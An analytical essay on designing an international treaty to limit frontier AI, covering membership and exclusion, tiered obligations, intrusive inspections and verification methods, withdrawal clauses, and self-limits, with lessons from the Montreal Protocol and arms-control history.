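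States also differ in what they gain by staying out. Unlike most states, China would give up a chance of catching the leader by joining, and it would have to do so while the leader controlled China's supply of chips. A restriction that a small state sees as a consequence of staying out can therefore look to China like an attempt to keep it weak.

### Who joins, and when

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a treaty's founders should begin with a few states rather than invite everyone at once. If eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, set a common limit by majority vote, the sixth state gets its way because it is in the middle. If the five most willing states begin alone, the third gets its way, and the limit is much stricter. They can admit others later, as those states become willing to accept that limit.

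Gilligan (2004) gave that illustration in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* but disagreed with the conclusion, showing that it depends on every party having the same limit. If states negotiate a separate limit for each party, a reluctant state can join with a small cut without loosening the others' limits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had different permitted levels, and they accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption when it took effect in 1989.

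Tiers are one way for a treaty to have both many members and demanding obligations, but they also rank those members. MIRI's proposed ceiling on training runs avoids this ranking because every party accepts the same limit, but each reluctant state that joins the negotiations could push that limit up.

Gilligan also distinguishes benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, such as low tariffs, from those they cannot, such as a healthy ozone layer. If nobody builds dangerous AI, outsiders are safer too, so they are tempted to leave the restraint to others. The Montreal Protocol's parties offset this temptation with money and trade, which they could withhold from outsiders. An AI treaty could use access to chips in the same way.

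Even if founders avoid the trade-off at first, it may appear later. Bearce and Eldredge argue in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the main world trade agreement before it promoted trade among their members less as membership grew. In a draft of the study, they connect this to the WTO's practice of deciding by consensus, which lets a reluctant newcomer hold back the other members.

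Open membership reassures a rival only if the rival could actually join. In Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?*, the political scientist Christina Davis argues that states deliberately write vague entry rules so that they can choose whom to admit. She finds that alignment with powerful members predicts admission better than economic policy or good government does, and that rivals face more conditions and delays. China's entry into the world trade system took 15 years, from 1986 to 2001. A treaty could reduce this discretion by publishing an entry test and admitting any state that passes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any state join without a test.

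The treaty could also let its members belong to other groups. Signing would then be weaker evidence of hostility toward the rival, which addresses the objection to the exclusivity letter that the US State Department drafted in August. WTO members already belong to many overlapping trade agreements. Overlapping membership would be harder to manage for AI, because a member of two groups might pass technology from one to the other.

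### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspection is the most direct way to raise d, but it can make the inspected state less safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that many arms agreements fail for this reason. An agreement must reveal enough to show one side that the other is complying, but not enough to show how to defeat it. Their model implies that without this side effect, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could allow more inspection until cheating was nearly certain to be detected.

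Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspections thorough enough to rule out secret weapons would also have revealed how to find and kill him. He had reason to fear this, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction of the inspectors as proof that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

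Governments avoid the problem when they can check compliance from outside. Talks on freezing US and Soviet missile numbers failed in 1964. A similar agreement succeeded in 1972, by which time both sides had good spy satellites. The naval treaties between the wars could also cover battleships because no government could hide one under construction.

Changing the inspection method can also help. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides later agreed on narrower checks. At one Soviet plant, American inspectors used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

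Coe and Vaynman rely partly on what officials said at the time, but a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can cite secrecy instead. Vaynman has since looked at timing as well as design. In her 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty caused by political change inside a state, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible. The missile ban fits this argument, since the talks revived after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

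AI looks like a hard case for inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI. A single data centre may hold a company's models, its customers' data and military work, so an inspector looking for a banned training run could see all of them.

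The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges this risk. It would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then move to tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would require fewer visits. Inspectors would also interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, because limiting hardware does not stop people from improving algorithms.

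Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Even weak methods can add up. If each caught a cheat only 20% of the time, the six together would catch one with probability

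1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74,

which exceeds the 0.6 that the opening example required. But this calculation assumes that the methods fail independently, and a government able to intimidate its engineers might defeat all three that rely on people at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states use AI agents built to generally obey their government but refuse any order that would break a named treaty. This might reduce the need to watch how a government uses each agent. The other parties would still need some inspections to make sure that the government wasn't running a second agent that obeyed every order.

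Treaty benefits can reduce the need for inspection. In the opening example, benefits worth 5 cut the detection required from 0.6 to 0.4, which might spare a state the most intrusive visits. But they work only if a complying state can count on keeping them. *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing promises to share AI's benefits among the main obstacles to an agreement, and in June 2026 allies lost access to two Anthropic models although they had broken no promise. If a complying state expects to lose 40% of its benefits anyway, cheating puts 3 at risk instead of 5, and the detection required rises to 6/13, or about 0.46.

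Inspecting every member equally avoids resentment over rank, but it requires the strongest state to open its own laboratories. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying could limit what that state reveals, if both sides trusted the inspectors to keep secrets. Some governments would not trust them, because the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy. To reassure a rival outside the treaty, the members would also have to publish the inspection results, since the rival would otherwise learn nothing from them.

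### When should the limits end?

Outsiders and parties both want to know how long an AI treaty would last. The July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared eight earlier agreements and found that none defines the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover a party that wants to leave early.

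| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan's notice ended it for everyone |
| NPT | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | North Korea, in dispute |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | None; Russia suspended its part in 2023 |
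| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Twelve months, but no exit during a war | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Unlimited | One year | The United States left twice |

Finke imagines that the NATO members and China have signed a cap on training compute, and looks for a condition that would show when they could safely raise it. Every candidate has a weakness. If the cap has a fixed end date, developers can prepare to race when it expires. If the condition is a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep the cap can cause one. An expert council might weigh the dangers differently from the governments it advises. If the cap ends only when a joint global AI project exists, any state whose participation is essential can prevent the cap from ending.

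He therefore recommends limits for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree to those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The ozone agreements began with research and added limits later, but he puts limits first because AI moves too fast to wait for them.

A party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A party that gave notice the day an outsider started building one would be free to respond by the time the data centre opened. If the outsider built in secret for the first two months, the treaty would still bind the party for two months after the opening.

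Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically reach the frontier. With the clause, an outsider could begin to undo the treaty's limits by building a single large data centre, which would give the parties a strong reason to stop the construction by threats or sabotage. A short notice period makes it easier for a nervous government to join, but a government that prepared in advance could be training a new model four months after announcing its departure.

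A rival under chip restrictions may care more about the terms for lifting them than about the treaty's length. The Montreal Protocol specified what outsiders had to do to restore their trade. Under Finke's recommendation, parties and outsiders could wait up to five years to learn the conditions.

### Limits on the inner group

The parties can also try to reassure a rival by restricting themselves. A coalition that planned to dominate the rival would be reluctant to accept a binding cap on its own AI, so accepting one would be evidence against such a plan. The cap is much weaker evidence if the rival cannot check compliance, because a hostile coalition could promise a cap and ignore it.

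The United States made a sacrifice of this kind when it gave up its claim to a last reserve of chemical weapons. It lost little military strength, because it had nuclear weapons and a powerful conventional force. An American cap on frontier AI would be a far greater sacrifice and therefore more convincing, but only if it covered what the rival feared. NATO's promises about troops and nuclear weapons did not reassure Russia about enlargement. Similarly, a cap on the size of chatbots would do little to reassure a Chinese government worried about AI-guided weapons.

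Parties that hesitate to bind themselves while a rival is free can make the limit depend on the rival's behaviour. Britain, France and the United States did so in 1936, when they agreed to keep battleship guns to 14 inches unless Japan refused the same limit. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. The clause protected the parties from being left behind, but it could not restrain a government that had already decided to build 18-inch guns.

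### Features that work against each other

Exclusion creates the most serious conflict because it gives states a reason to join but also gives a rival a reason to fear the group. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the rival could join on terms it would accept. As in the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to speed up its AI programme, a penalty deters only if the rival can avoid it by holding back.

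A trade limit can restrain a rival if the parties would lift it as soon as the rival accepted the same rules. If they would keep the limit regardless, it would add to the rival's fear without giving it any reason to hold back.

A coalition that wants to prevent dangerous AI could offer China membership on equal terms, but one that wants to stay ahead of China could not, because equal membership would give away the lead it was formed to protect. Adding language about openness to the treaty would not resolve this conflict.

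Temporary tiers create a different problem, because states can expand an activity before their limits begin. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries use more CFCs during a ten-year delay, and China's production grew considerably before it had to fall. The parties could tolerate this because the ozone layer would recover slowly anyway. An AI treaty with a ten-year delay for some states would let them train the systems it banned for everyone else. A delay of a few months might be safe, but it would be too short to attract many governments.

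Limits on the inner group can also weaken enforcement. Parties that stop developing frontier AI lose some of the lead that would help them respond to cheating. Keeping that lead in reserve gives the rival reason to doubt their restraint. They could use other penalties, such as trade limits, but these work least well against the state they most need to deter.
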